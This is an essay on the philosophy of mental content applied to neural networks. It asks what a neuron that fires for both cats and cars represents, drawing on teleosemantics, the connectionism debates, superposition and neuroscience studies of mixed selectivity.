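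Sharing that results from a shortage of room has a different history from incidental sharing. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, each feature takes up between zero and one dimension's worth of a layer's capacity, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Training may ignore a feature, give it a dimension of its own or make it share, depending on how much it matters to the loss. When room is short, sharing a neuron can itself lower the loss, whereas incidental sharing is just left over from the network's starting point. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) offers some evidence that sharing is sometimes unnecessary. Networks whose neurons started with a negative bias, and so fired less readily, ended up with more single-feature neurons and about the same loss on the task.

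In the case of an incidental neuron that Lecomte and colleagues describe, the two features landed on the same neuron by accident, but training strengthened each response because it was useful. So on a theory that ties content to selection, there is as much reason to say that the neuron represents aeroplanes as that it represents dogs. The traditional verdict, that the neuron represents one feature and fires for the other by mistake, would require a different history, in which one of the responses never helped and did too little harm for training to remove it.

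| How the response to cars arose | What training selected | Natural verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It helped to label cars, as the response to cats helped to label cats | Each response separately | Two contents, "cat" and "car" |
| The network benefited from grouping cats with cars, for example to rule out landscapes | The joint response | "Cat or car" |
| It was there by chance, and removing it brought little benefit | Only the response to cats | "Cat", with 38 errors on cars |

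The neuron in the final network could fire for the same photographs under all three histories, so on a historical theory its firings alone are not enough to determine its content. Researchers who saved copies of the network during training could try to tell the histories apart by removing the neuron's response to cars from each copy and checking whether the loss got worse on cars, on cats or on everything else.

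Some philosophers doubt that training is the right kind of history to give a neuron content. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force for language models, which are selected for linguistic adequacy. The worry is weaker for an image classifier, which is trained to recognize what photographs show, though it too learned from labels that people wrote. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that rewarding a system only for predicting the next word doesn't show that predicting words is all it does, because a learning objective doesn't completely describe what training produces. A defender of teleosemantics could add that a component may have been useful for prediction because it carried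 information about cats.

### Shea: information that explains success

Shea's theory keeps the link with selection but drops Millikan's dedicated consumer, because components of a brain or a deep network often feed into many others, and it is often impossible to say which one is *the* consumer of a given state. Shea starts instead from the whole system and its task functions, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly over a range of inputs and conditions, and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised. A designer's intentions can take the place of stabilisation. For InceptionV1, labelling cats "cat" and cars "car" are plausible task functions.

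On Shea's account, a component represents a condition if it carries information about that condition that directly explains how the system performs its task functions. An explanation is not direct if it depends on a further correlation. For example, the frog's state correlates with little black things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things tend to be flies. Shea also allows structural correspondences, in which relations among components mirror relations in the world.

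Shea applies this to ALCOVE, a small neural network that we can imagine has learned to sort objects into two boxes by category. A unit in its middle layer becomes active for one particular object. Its activity also raises the probability that the object has certain visible features, belongs to category A and will go into box A. Shea takes the unit to represent the particular object, because the network then follows an intelligible procedure, from features to object to category. If the unit represented the category as well, the explanation would leave out a step that the network uses.

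Shea has two reasons to reject "cat or car" as the neuron's content. Information is exploitable only if the component raises the probability of the condition for a single reason, and our neuron raises the probability of "cat or car" for two, one involving whiskers and the other headlights. Disjunctions also generally make poor causal explanations. Suppose a species of frog evolved by eating three species of fly. Shea would say that the frog's state represents flies, not "species 1, 2 or 3", because "fly" is a more natural category that covers all three. Nobody has found a natural category that covers cats and cars and excludes most other things.

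Yet a test that Shea offers as evidence of content seems to favour the disjunction. The test is to find the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. If the neuron fired only for cats, it might help with cats, but the network would lose a source of evidence about cars. If it fired only for cats and cars, the network would lose nothing and would no longer have to deal with misleading signals from foxes. Shea blocks this result by limiting the test to natural properties. Without that limit, contrived conditions such as "the object is at this position and there is no noise anywhere in the system" would do best.

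Excluding unnatural contents is harder to defend for this neuron than for the contrived cases. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga rejects the suggestion that a dragonfly's neurons might represent "mosquito or pellet" instead of "mosquito", partly because pellets played no role in the evolution of those neurons. One might as well propose "mosquito or flying pig", and explaining what is wrong with such properties is a general philosophical problem, not a special one for theories of content. But cars did appear in the neuron's training, and responding to them most likely helped. Anyone who rejects "cat or car" as unnatural therefore needs another way to account for the neuron's success with cars.

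On Shea's theory, one vehicle can have two contents. For example, when a chicken sees a predator, it makes a call that warns other chickens and tells the predator it has been seen. Each audience relies on different information. Likewise, if one group of later neurons uses our neuron to help recognise cats and another uses it to help recognise cars, Shea's theory favours two contents.

The human brain has a system for estimating number, which responds to the number of objects, tones or flashes of light, while something else keeps track of which kind of thing people are counting. Shea takes the system to represent number in every context, rather than tones in one and flashes in another, because this better explains how people can compare the number of tones with the number of objects. If cats and cars shared a property that later layers used for both, the same reasoning would favour that property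 as the neuron's content. No such property is known, so for now the chicken's call is the better model.

### Functions from designers and users

On all the theories based on selection, what a network's neurons represent now depends partly on the network's history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes replacing that history with people's purposes. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do it. A component has a deployment function if it contributes to the system's function by doing something in particular, such as carrying information about cats.

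On this proposal, a neuron such as unit 55 can have a function that no engineer intended or knows about. The analogy is with Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to the durability the Romans wanted.

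The proposal has advantages for neural networks. Researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to a model's current use, and that contribution may differ from its role in training. The theory also covers components with no training history, such as the hand-set replacements for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which had a purpose although training never selected them.

The verdict on the cat-and-car neuron depends on how people use the network. If they use it to label all kinds of photographs, the neuron helps label both cats and cars, so it has two functions and presumably two contents, the same result as on the most likely training history. If someone installs the same network in a cat flap to open the door for cats, the response to cars no longer contributes to anything, so the neuron represents cats and responding to a car is an error. In a car park, the neuron would represent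 cars and responding to a cat would be an error, even though the weights are identical.

The theory therefore gives a single, definite content where the others don't, but only because the user has narrowed the task. For a user who needs both responses, the content is as indefinite as before. And if the cat flap and the car park send their photographs to the same copy of the network, the same firing has a different content for each customer. This may be acceptable to those who want content to serve practical explanations, but it would not satisfy Shea, who bases content on causal facts that don't depend on anyone's interests.

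### Leftover indeterminacy

If a theory doesn't settle which of several contents a representation has, one response is to accept the indeterminacy. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls a theory indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having two or more contents. Those contents form the representation's "indeterminacy profile". An indeterminate theory still rules out many contents. A crude causal theory may not settle whether a thought is about your mother's height or your visit home for Christmas, if both helped cause it, but it does rule out the first man on the moon.

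Bergman asks that a theory of content account for the contents people ordinarily assign and for the roles content plays in explanation. Content should make error possible and help explain the behaviour a representation contributes to, and representations should carry information about what they represent. Bergman argues that indeterminate versions of teleosemantics can meet these demands.

The frog's indeterminacy is tolerable partly because its candidate contents usually agree. Most small, dark, moving things near a frog are both flies and food, so a snap that is correct on one candidate is usually correct on the others. The candidates "cat" and "car" almost never agree. Of the neuron's 100 firings, 98 are correct on one candidate and wrong on the other, and the 2 caused by foxes are wrong on both. Whatever one thinks of the frog, content this indeterminate leaves the correctness of 98 firings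 unsettled, so it can't do the first thing that Bergman asks of content.

Shea also accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems, for instance between "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object", but argues that it shrinks as a system gains interacting parts. Shea's example is a brain circuit for judging either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Its colour signal may mean "most of the dots are red" or "the display is mostly red". A second signal, which indicates when colour is relevant, is indeterminate in the same way. But the circuit's responses make sense only if we interpret both signals alike, so settling the meaning of one settles the meaning of the other. Other parts of the network might similarly help us interpret the neuron, since an active ear detector would favour "cat", but the neuron by itself would remain as ambiguous as before.

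Artiga would rather remove the indeterminacy, and divides it into two kinds. Horizontal indeterminacy concerns stages along one causal path, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on a dragonfly's retina. Vertical indeterminacy concerns properties of the same thing, such as being a mosquito, being nutritious and being small. Millikan's theory deals with the horizontal kind, because light on the retina doesn't feed a dragonfly, but Artiga thinks it leaves the vertical kind unresolved. We also can't say that the dragonfly represents all the properties at once, since no scientist would accept "a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito" as the content.

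For the vertical kind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution by Manolo Martínez, which Artiga combines with Millikan's theory and extends. On this solution, the content is the natural kind that explains why the properties so often occur together. Smallness, darkness and food value go together near a frog because flies have all three, so the frog represents flies. This works well for the half of unit 55 that responds to cat faces and cat legs. These occur together because cats have both, so "cat" describes that half better than "cat face or cat leg".

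It doesn't work for the other half. Cats and cars are neither stages on one causal path nor properties of one thing, so the neuron's indeterminacy is neither horizontal nor vertical. No kind of thing in the world explains why the neuron responds to both, and the explanation is probably a fact about the network, such as a shortage of neurons or how its weights happened to be initialized.

Artiga says that a theory suffers from indeterminacy if it assigns multiple contents where science and common sense support a single one. Most people expect a single content for the frog and the dragonfly. But neither science nor common sense supports a single content for a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a theory that assigns it both "cat" and "car" doesn't suffer from indeterminacy in Artiga's sense.

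## How did the connectionism debates treat meaning spread over many units?

Most theories of content start with a vehicle, meaning something that represents, and explain what it represents. But a neuron that fires for both cats and cars may be the wrong vehicle to start with. In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units, proposed that the vehicle is usually a pattern of activity across many units. Philosophers then argued about whether such patterns have definite contents and which parts of a network could carry content.

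### Units that stand for sets

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrasted local representations, in which each item has its own unit, with distributed ones. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items.

On this definition, units that respond to many things are normal, and Hinton and colleagues showed that such units can make a code more precise. Suppose a layer has to record the position of a dot on a sheet of paper, and each unit comes on when the dot is inside that unit's circular zone. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so larger, overlapping zones give more distinct patterns, even though each unit is less informative by itself. For *n* zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy is proportional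 to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32 for an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe.

For things that have no position, Hinton and colleagues replaced zones with sets of items. A unit comes on for any member of its set, and the active units together pick out the item that belongs to all their sets. If one unit fires for cats and cars and another for cats and lamps, only a cat will activate both. This is a good defence of the disjunctive answer from earlier. "Cat or car" would be the neuron's own content, and "cat" would be the content of the pattern. But Hinton and colleagues recommended sets where belonging to one implies something about belonging to others, and it isn't clear that "cat or car" is such a set.

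They also calculated when such a code fails. In their example, units in a middle layer each respond to a set of words, and each unit supports every component of meaning that occurs in any of its words. A component becomes active only if all the active middle units support it. The word "cat" should activate "animal", but it might also activate "metal" if, by chance, every active unit has some metal thing in its set. If each word activates *u* units, each unit responds to *w* words, and a fraction *p* of all words have the component, the probability of a false component is

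f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

The inner term, (1 − p)^(w−1), is the chance that none of the other words in a unit's set has the component. With u = 40 and w = 80, there are twice as many words as middle units. If 1 per cent of words have the component, *f* is about 4 in 100 billion, but if 10 per cent have it, *f* is about 99 per cent. So the pattern can pick out one meaning even though no single unit does, if each component of meaning is rare.

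Hinton and colleagues also trained a network of this type on 20 strings of letters with randomly chosen meanings, using 20 middle units, and it gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing a middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas removing a unit from a network with one unit per word would have wiped out a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word. These 83 definite but wrong meanings are a good reason to attribute both content and error to the whole pattern.

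### Superposition as the essence of distribution

In the doctoral thesis *Distributed Representation*, Tim van Gelder looked for what the many uses of "distributed" had in common and concluded that the essence of distribution is superposition, meaning "multiple contents represented over the same space". According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder's 1991 account counts two items as superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be units, which hold different patterns at different times, or weights, which store many associations at once. Superposition in this sense comes in degrees and depends on how one defines and measures the resources.

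This condition is weaker than the one Elhage and colleagues later gave the same name. The earlier pair of neurons, n1 and n2, meets it because each neuron helps encode both cats and cars, but the pair is not in superposition in the modern sense.

Van Gelder's definition fits the view that the cat-and-car neuron has several contents, but it doesn't support that view over its rivals. It assumes several contents and describes how they share a vehicle, without explaining why the vehicle doesn't have one disjunctive content instead. Van Gelder's later reference article, *Distributed vs. local representation*, suggests that it may be a mistake to define distribution in this way, by how items correspond to resources.

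There is at least some experimental evidence that items share weights. Andy Clark argued in *Superpositional connectionism* that superposed storage is clearest during learning and when a network goes on to learn new tasks. Hinton and colleagues had already found such an effect. They added noise to the connections of their word network, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained it on most of the words. Its accuracy also improved substantially on the words they had left out, even though words and meanings had been paired at random. Each weight had helped to store all the words, so retraining on some of them also corrected the weights for the rest.

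### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

If the content belongs to the pattern, we can ask whether parts of the pattern have contents of their own. Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, addressed this with an example that Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate. Assuming that each unit stands for one simple property, we find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee.

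| Property | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference represents coffee only as it is in a cup. If we started with a can of ground coffee, the difference might include brown powder and a burnt odour, but no hot liquid and nothing touching porcelain. Smolensky concluded that coffee has many similar patterns rather than a single one, and that what they have in common explains why the network treats coffee in similar ways across contexts. The division into parts is also only approximate, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the coffee and the cup together, not to either alone.

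So a word-like content such as "coffee" has no exact vehicle, although each pattern in its context has a fairly clear interpretation. Smolensky took a similar view of error. He held that an internal state represents its surroundings correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals, and that when the system fails, we can't in general trace the failure to a particular state or part of a state. If the network labels a fox "cat", there may be no fact that makes the cat-and-car neuron's firing the mistake. This seems right when many units contribute equally to a failure, but we could trace some failures to a single unit with the earlier test of switching the neuron off.

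### Are the parts really there?

Smolensky was answering Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argued that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes the same content wherever it occurs, as words do in a sentence. They objected that a list of active units has no such arrangement, so the units for "John", "Mary" and "loves" would be active in both cases, with nothing to show who loves whom.

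McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the result as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, they lack an adequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by building sentence-like symbols out of units, they lack an alternative to the symbolic theory. Smolensky replied that the argument applies only to networks with a single unit for each whole state of affairs. In a distributed network, he said, the patterns have parts. For example, the pattern for a cup with coffee includes a part for coffee.

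Fodor and McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that patterns that change with context are the wrong kind of parts to explain systematicity, because the explanation depends on different representations sharing the same parts. If the pattern for coffee changes with the container, then "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee" don't share a part that stands for coffee.

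Smolensky also had a more exact method, the tensor product. It multiplies every entry of a vector for John by every entry of a vector for the role of lover, does the same for Mary and the role of loved one, and adds the results. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then have different sums, and a network can recover each person from either sum. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that the parts of such a sum are not really present. They argued that the word "John" is on the page when we write "John loves Mary", but when a network holds the sum, only the sum exists, so the parts can't cause anything.

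Their objection also applies to our two neurons. When an image shows both a cat and a car, the neurons have the activations (1, 0), the sum of the cat's contribution (½, ½) and the car's contribution (½, −½). But neither contribution occurs by itself, and countless other pairs also sum to (1, 0). A defender can answer that a later neuron may compute n1 + n2, which recovers the cat feature. The cat's contribution then affects later computation, even though no separate part of the layer holds it. This seems a good answer to the worry about causes, but it also means that which components count as real depends on what the rest of the network does with the sum.

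Hadley pointed out that Fodor and McLaughlin also relied on a principle of necessity, which requires that a network's design make it systematic as a matter of law. It isn't enough that someone can build a systematic network. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would meet this requirement. The principle concerns whether networks can explain human thought, and a network could fail to meet it while its patterns still had definite parts.

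### Sixteen propositions in one small network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990) drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage. It started from the everyday view that beliefs are separate states. Someone can forget one thing and nothing else, and can reach a conclusion from one belief without using another that would have led to the same conclusion. For example, Inspector Clouseau may know both that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, but use only one of these beliefs to conclude that the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used. Ramsey and colleagues call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity.

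They then trained a network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have legs"). Sixteen input units encoded each proposition, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. Four hidden units connected the inputs to a single output, which had to exceed 0.9 for true propositions and stay below 0.1 for false ones. The network had 68 weights and 5 biases (constants added to the units' sums), so training stored everything it learned in 73 numbers.

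Ramsey and colleagues argued that no subset of Network A's weights and biases encodes "Dogs have fur". Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each helps to encode many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether that stored proposition played a role in a particular answer. They then trained Network B on Network A's sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no such things as beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They took no position on whether human memory works this way.

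The comparison between the networks is weak evidence because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the *same* sixteen propositions could also differ in many places. A better test would be to start from Network A, train it on "Fish have eggs" while keeping the other answers fixed, and see which numbers changed.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether networks might store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence without affecting the others. They conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought the burden was on critics to show that one was likely.

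Ramsey and colleagues also rejected their critics' suggestion that a belief is a pattern of hidden activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a distinct point in a four-dimensional space. They objected that beliefs last for years, whereas a network has only one such pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the input. The critics then suggested that a belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the disposition for one proposition can't be separated from the dispositions for the others, because the same weights underlie all of them.

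Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that the network has no separate part for each proposition, but denied that stored propositions therefore cause nothing, since a state can be spread out and still have effects. Egan compared beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Egan also reported a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one distributed representation can be added or deleted by itself. The example shows that a network can store items in overlapping form and still lose them one at a time, but not that trained networks usually do.

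The argument is less damaging for the cat-and-car neuron than it first seems. Ramsey and colleagues thought that the network encodes the set of propositions collectively, while none of its hidden units is a symbol for anything. That supports the view that a single unit has no content of its own. But they rejected activation patterns as vehicles of belief because beliefs last, and nobody expects a neuron in an image classifier to hold a lasting belief. Its activation is supposed to represent what is in the current photograph, so the objection that patterns are temporary doesn't apply.

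### Position in activation space

In the philosopher Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, the content of a pattern of activation over many units depends on its position in activation space relative to other patterns. The pattern for cats means what it does partly because it lies near the pattern for foxes and far from the pattern for cars. One attraction of this theory is that two people whose concepts differ slightly can still have similar meanings.

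In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore returned to their 1992 objection that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If one network has an axis for furriness, we need to know which axis of the other also stands for furriness, and that is again a question about sameness of content. If so, a theory that appeals to similarity still has to explain sameness of content.

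Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell responded by comparing distances between activation patterns within each network. This method doesn't require matching one network's units to the other's, so it can compare a network with two hidden units to one with three.

| | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Fox | (3, 0) | (5, 8, 8) |
| Car | (3, 4) | (13, 12, 0) |
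| Distance from cat to fox | 3 | 9 |
| Distance from fox to car | 4 | 12 |
| Distance from cat to car | 5 | 15 |

Two networks can arrange their activation patterns in the same shape even if no axis of one matches an axis of the other, for example when every distance between patterns in the second is three times the corresponding distance in the first. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units. By their measure, the hidden layers reached similar arrangements. They followed this with a longer paper in 2000.

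This answers the objection that the axes must match. But it has the same limit that Landau and Keren found in kernel alignment, since a shared arrangement doesn't explain why a pattern has one content rather than another. To fill in the table, we had to know which pattern each network produced for a cat, so we matched the patterns by what caused them.

Later work has also made the finding look less general. Townsend (2023) extended the method to small face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can vary between networks and may not match intuitive concepts. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that similar distances can mislead researchers about how systems work, especially when they process complex stimuli. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that many competing measures now exist and researchers still disagree about what it means for two neural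 systems to be alike.

In a doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, and a 2007 article, Nicholas Shea argued that the vehicles in some networks are instead clusters of points in the activation space of a hidden layer. In a trained classifier, photographs of the same kind of thing tend to produce nearby patterns. When the network correctly classifies a new photograph, it does so because the photograph produces a pattern in the right cluster. Shea takes this explanation as a reason to think that the clusters have content.

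On this theory the cat-and-car neuron is one coordinate of the space, and it has a high value in two separate clusters. One cluster represents cats and the other represents cars, so a fox whose pattern falls in the cat cluster is misrepresented as a cat. The theory thus allows definite contents and ordinary errors without the disjunctive content "cat or car". It works less well for a photograph that shows both a cat and a car, since its pattern may fall in neither cluster. To represent many independent properties, a network would need a cluster for every combination.

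### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the word "distributed" has covered two competing strategies. The examples come from Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 described several ways for on-off neurons to represent the sixteen combinations of four colours and four shapes.

| Code | Neurons needed | What one active neuron indicates |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per coloured shape | 16 | One colour with one shape, such as a red circle |
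| One neuron per colour and one per shape | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| A number in binary for each coloured shape | 4 | One of eight coloured shapes, which need have nothing in common |

Thorpe ordered his codes from local to highly distributed. Olah thinks the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes are distributed in different ways. The eight-neuron code uses composition, in which separate features combine to represent an object. The four-neuron code uses superposition, and it works because only one coloured shape is present at a time.

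The strategies conflict because the number of patterns is limited. Eight on-off neurons have 2⁸ = 256 patterns. If eight features can each be present or absent independently, their combinations use all 256, leaving none for a ninth feature. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can store 256 items, but the items can't be combined. In many intermediate cases, only a few features are active at once, so most combinations never occur and the network can use the spare patterns for further features.

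This distinction separates several answers that the older debate treated as one. In the code with eight neurons, each neuron has a definite content, such as "red". In the binary code, the content of a single neuron is at most an arbitrary disjunction, and only the whole pattern picks out a coloured shape. Thorpe also described a mixed code, in which, for example, neurons A and B together indicate green, and D and E together indicate a square. Each of these neurons responds to a few features, and Olah finds it more natural to assign the content to sums such as A + B, which are directions in activation space. If unit 55 belongs to such a code, "cat" and "car" are the contents of two directions that both involve it.

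Olah also gives an example of why being able to read a property along a direction is not enough to show that the network represents that property. In the code with one neuron per coloured shape, we can add up the activations of the four neurons for red shapes to tell whether the object is red. But it would be odd to say that this network has a feature for red, since it uses a different neuron for each red shape.

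Researchers who now describe features as directions combine positions from opposing sides of the connectionism debates. Like Hinton and colleagues, they accept that each neuron helps to represent many things, and like Churchland, they look for content in the geometry of activation space. But like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they also want parts that contribute the same content wherever they occur. Finding such parts would reveal, at least for momentary activity, much of the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their own argument. Many researchers hope that sparse autoencoders can find it.

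The coffee example can test this hope. If a network has one direction for coffee and simply adds it to whatever else it represents, then subtracting the vector for the cup from the vector for the cup with coffee should give the same result as subtracting the vector for the can from the vector for the can with coffee. Smolensky predicted that the two results would only be similar. To the extent that they differ in a given network, its single direction for coffee is an average over contexts and misses part of what the network represents about the coffee in a particular cup.

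## What do neurons with mixed selectivity in the brain show?

The connectionists argued mainly from small artificial networks, but animal brains also contain neurons that respond to several things. Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if its firing depends on two or more task variables, which are things that vary during an experiment, such as the colour of a picture or the direction a monkey looks. They disagree about how common these neurons are, but many think the mixing helps the brain compute. If that is right, it might also explain neurons such as unit 55.

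### Linear and nonlinear mixing

To measure selectivity, researchers record a neuron's electrical pulses while an animal repeats a task many times, and work out the firing rate, the number of pulses per second. They then fit an equation that predicts the rate from the task variables. For two variables *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, the equation is

r = r₀ + ax + by + cxy,

where r₀ is the rate when both variables are 0. Statistical tests show which coefficients differ from zero by more than chance would explain. If only *a* does, the neuron has pure selectivity for *x*. If *a* and *b* do, it has linear mixed selectivity, and *x* has the same effect whatever the value of *y*. If *c* does, the mixing is nonlinear, because the effect of *x* then depends on *y*. Leaving out the constant r₀, a linear mixture is r = ax + by and a nonlinear one is r = ax + by + cxy. The neuron n1 from the earlier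 pair, with activation (X + Y)/2, is a linear mixture with a = b = ½.

Three neurons that respond identically to *x* alone and to *y* alone can differ when both are present:

| Present | Linear: x + y | "Or": x + y − xy | "Exactly one": x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If *x* is "cat" and *y* is "car", the middle neuron computes "cat or car" exactly. Photographs of a single thing can't distinguish it from the other two, so a test of unit 55 should include photographs of a cat with a car. If the unit responds no more strongly to both together than to either alone, that would favour the disjunction over a simple sum, although a summing neuron that had reached its maximum activation would respond the same way.

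The last column is the exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two variables is 1. No weighted sum of *x* and *y* can produce it. For any sum w₀ + w₁x + w₂y, the values for "neither" and "both" add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, and so do the values for "x only" and "y only". But for the exclusive-or, the first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2. Replacing *x* and *y* with any number of linearly mixed neurons doesn't help, because a weighted sum of those neurons is still a weighted sum of *x* and *y*.

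Adding a single nonlinear neuron lets a later neuron detect when exactly one of *x* and *y* is present, which it couldn't do with a weighted sum of *x* and *y* alone. Suppose the added neuron has the rate r = 0.3x + 0.5y + 0.4xy, which doesn't match any property that people would name. The later neuron can then compute 2.5x + 3.5y − 5r, which is 1 for *x* alone (2.5 − 1.5), 1 for *y* alone (3.5 − 2.5) and 0 for both (6 − 6). This works for any nonzero coefficient *c* on xy, but the weight on the mixed neuron is −2/c. If *c* were 0.04 instead of 0.4, the weight would be −50, and any noise in the mixed neuron's firing would be multiplied by 50.

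### More dimensions, more distinctions

In activation space, the four combinations of *x* and *y* are four points. If all the neurons mix linearly, the points are the corners of a flat parallelogram, and nonlinear mixing lifts one corner out of the plane. The four points have 16 subsets, including the empty set and the full set. A neuron that fires when a weighted sum of this activity exceeds a threshold can separate 14 of these subsets from the remaining points when the points lie in a plane, all except exclusive-or and its negation. It can separate all 16 when the points span three dimensions.

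Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argue in *Why neurons mix* (2016) that mixed selectivity is important for complex thought. Highly specialised neurons produce low-dimensional activity, which limits the responses that a simple readout can base on several variables at once. Neurons that mix variables in diverse, nonlinear ways produce high-dimensional activity, from which the same kind of readout can generate a huge number of responses.

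When the points lie flat, adding *x* moves the activity by the same amount in the same direction whatever the value of *y*, so a readout that has learned to detect *x* when *y* is absent will also detect it when *y* is present. Nonlinear mixing raises the dimensionality but loses some of this ability to generalise. Smolensky's patterns for coffee mix drink and container in this way, since they vary with the container.

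### Two experiments on monkeys

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, tested these ideas on recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning and memory. Two monkeys saw two pictures in succession and had to remember them in order. In one version of the task they judged whether a later sequence was the same, and in the other they picked out the two pictures by looking at them in the original order. With four pictures there are 12 possible sequences, so the two versions gave 24 conditions.

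Many of the neurons responded to combinations of the picture, its position in the sequence and the version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues altered the recorded data so that no neuron's average firing rate differed between, for example, the two versions. A decoder could still use the whole population's activity to distinguish the versions, because the neurons kept their responses to particular combinations. So a population can carry information about a variable even if none of its neurons is selective for that variable alone.

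Rigotti et al. (2013) estimated the dimensionality of the neural responses by counting how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear readout could make. Dimensionality was close to its maximum on trials where the monkeys remembered the pictures correctly, and fell sharply on error trials. The identity of the pictures could still be decoded on error trials, and the drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses. This is good evidence that the mixtures matter for behaviour, but it is correlational. Inattention, for example, might have caused both the errors and the loss of the mixtures.

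A later study of mice, *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, used an actual exclusive-or. The mice saw two cues in sequence, and the direction of the reward depended on the combination. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, neurons carried 86 per cent less information about the exclusive-or on trials when the mice turned the wrong way. The mice seemed just as engaged on those trials, which took them about as long as the correct ones. A neuron that computes the exclusive-or stands for an odd disjunction when described in terms of the cues, "this cue then that one, or that one then this one", but for something simple when described in terms of the task, such as "the reward is on the left".

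Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, found mixtures that were closer to linear. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots and looked at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a signal given on each trial. The analysis covered 388 single-neuron recordings and 1,014 recordings that each combined several nearby neurons. A combined recording could look mixed even if each neuron in it were pure, but the two types gave equivalent results.

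Mante and colleagues found that single neurons reflected motion, colour, context (which judgement the monkey had to make) and the monkey's upcoming choice, in nearly every combination. Some neurons responded to only one of these variables, but they lay on a continuum with the rest instead of forming a separate group. The researchers then used regression to find a direction in the population's activity for each variable. These directions separated all four variables in one monkey, but in the other the directions for colour and choice largely coincided.

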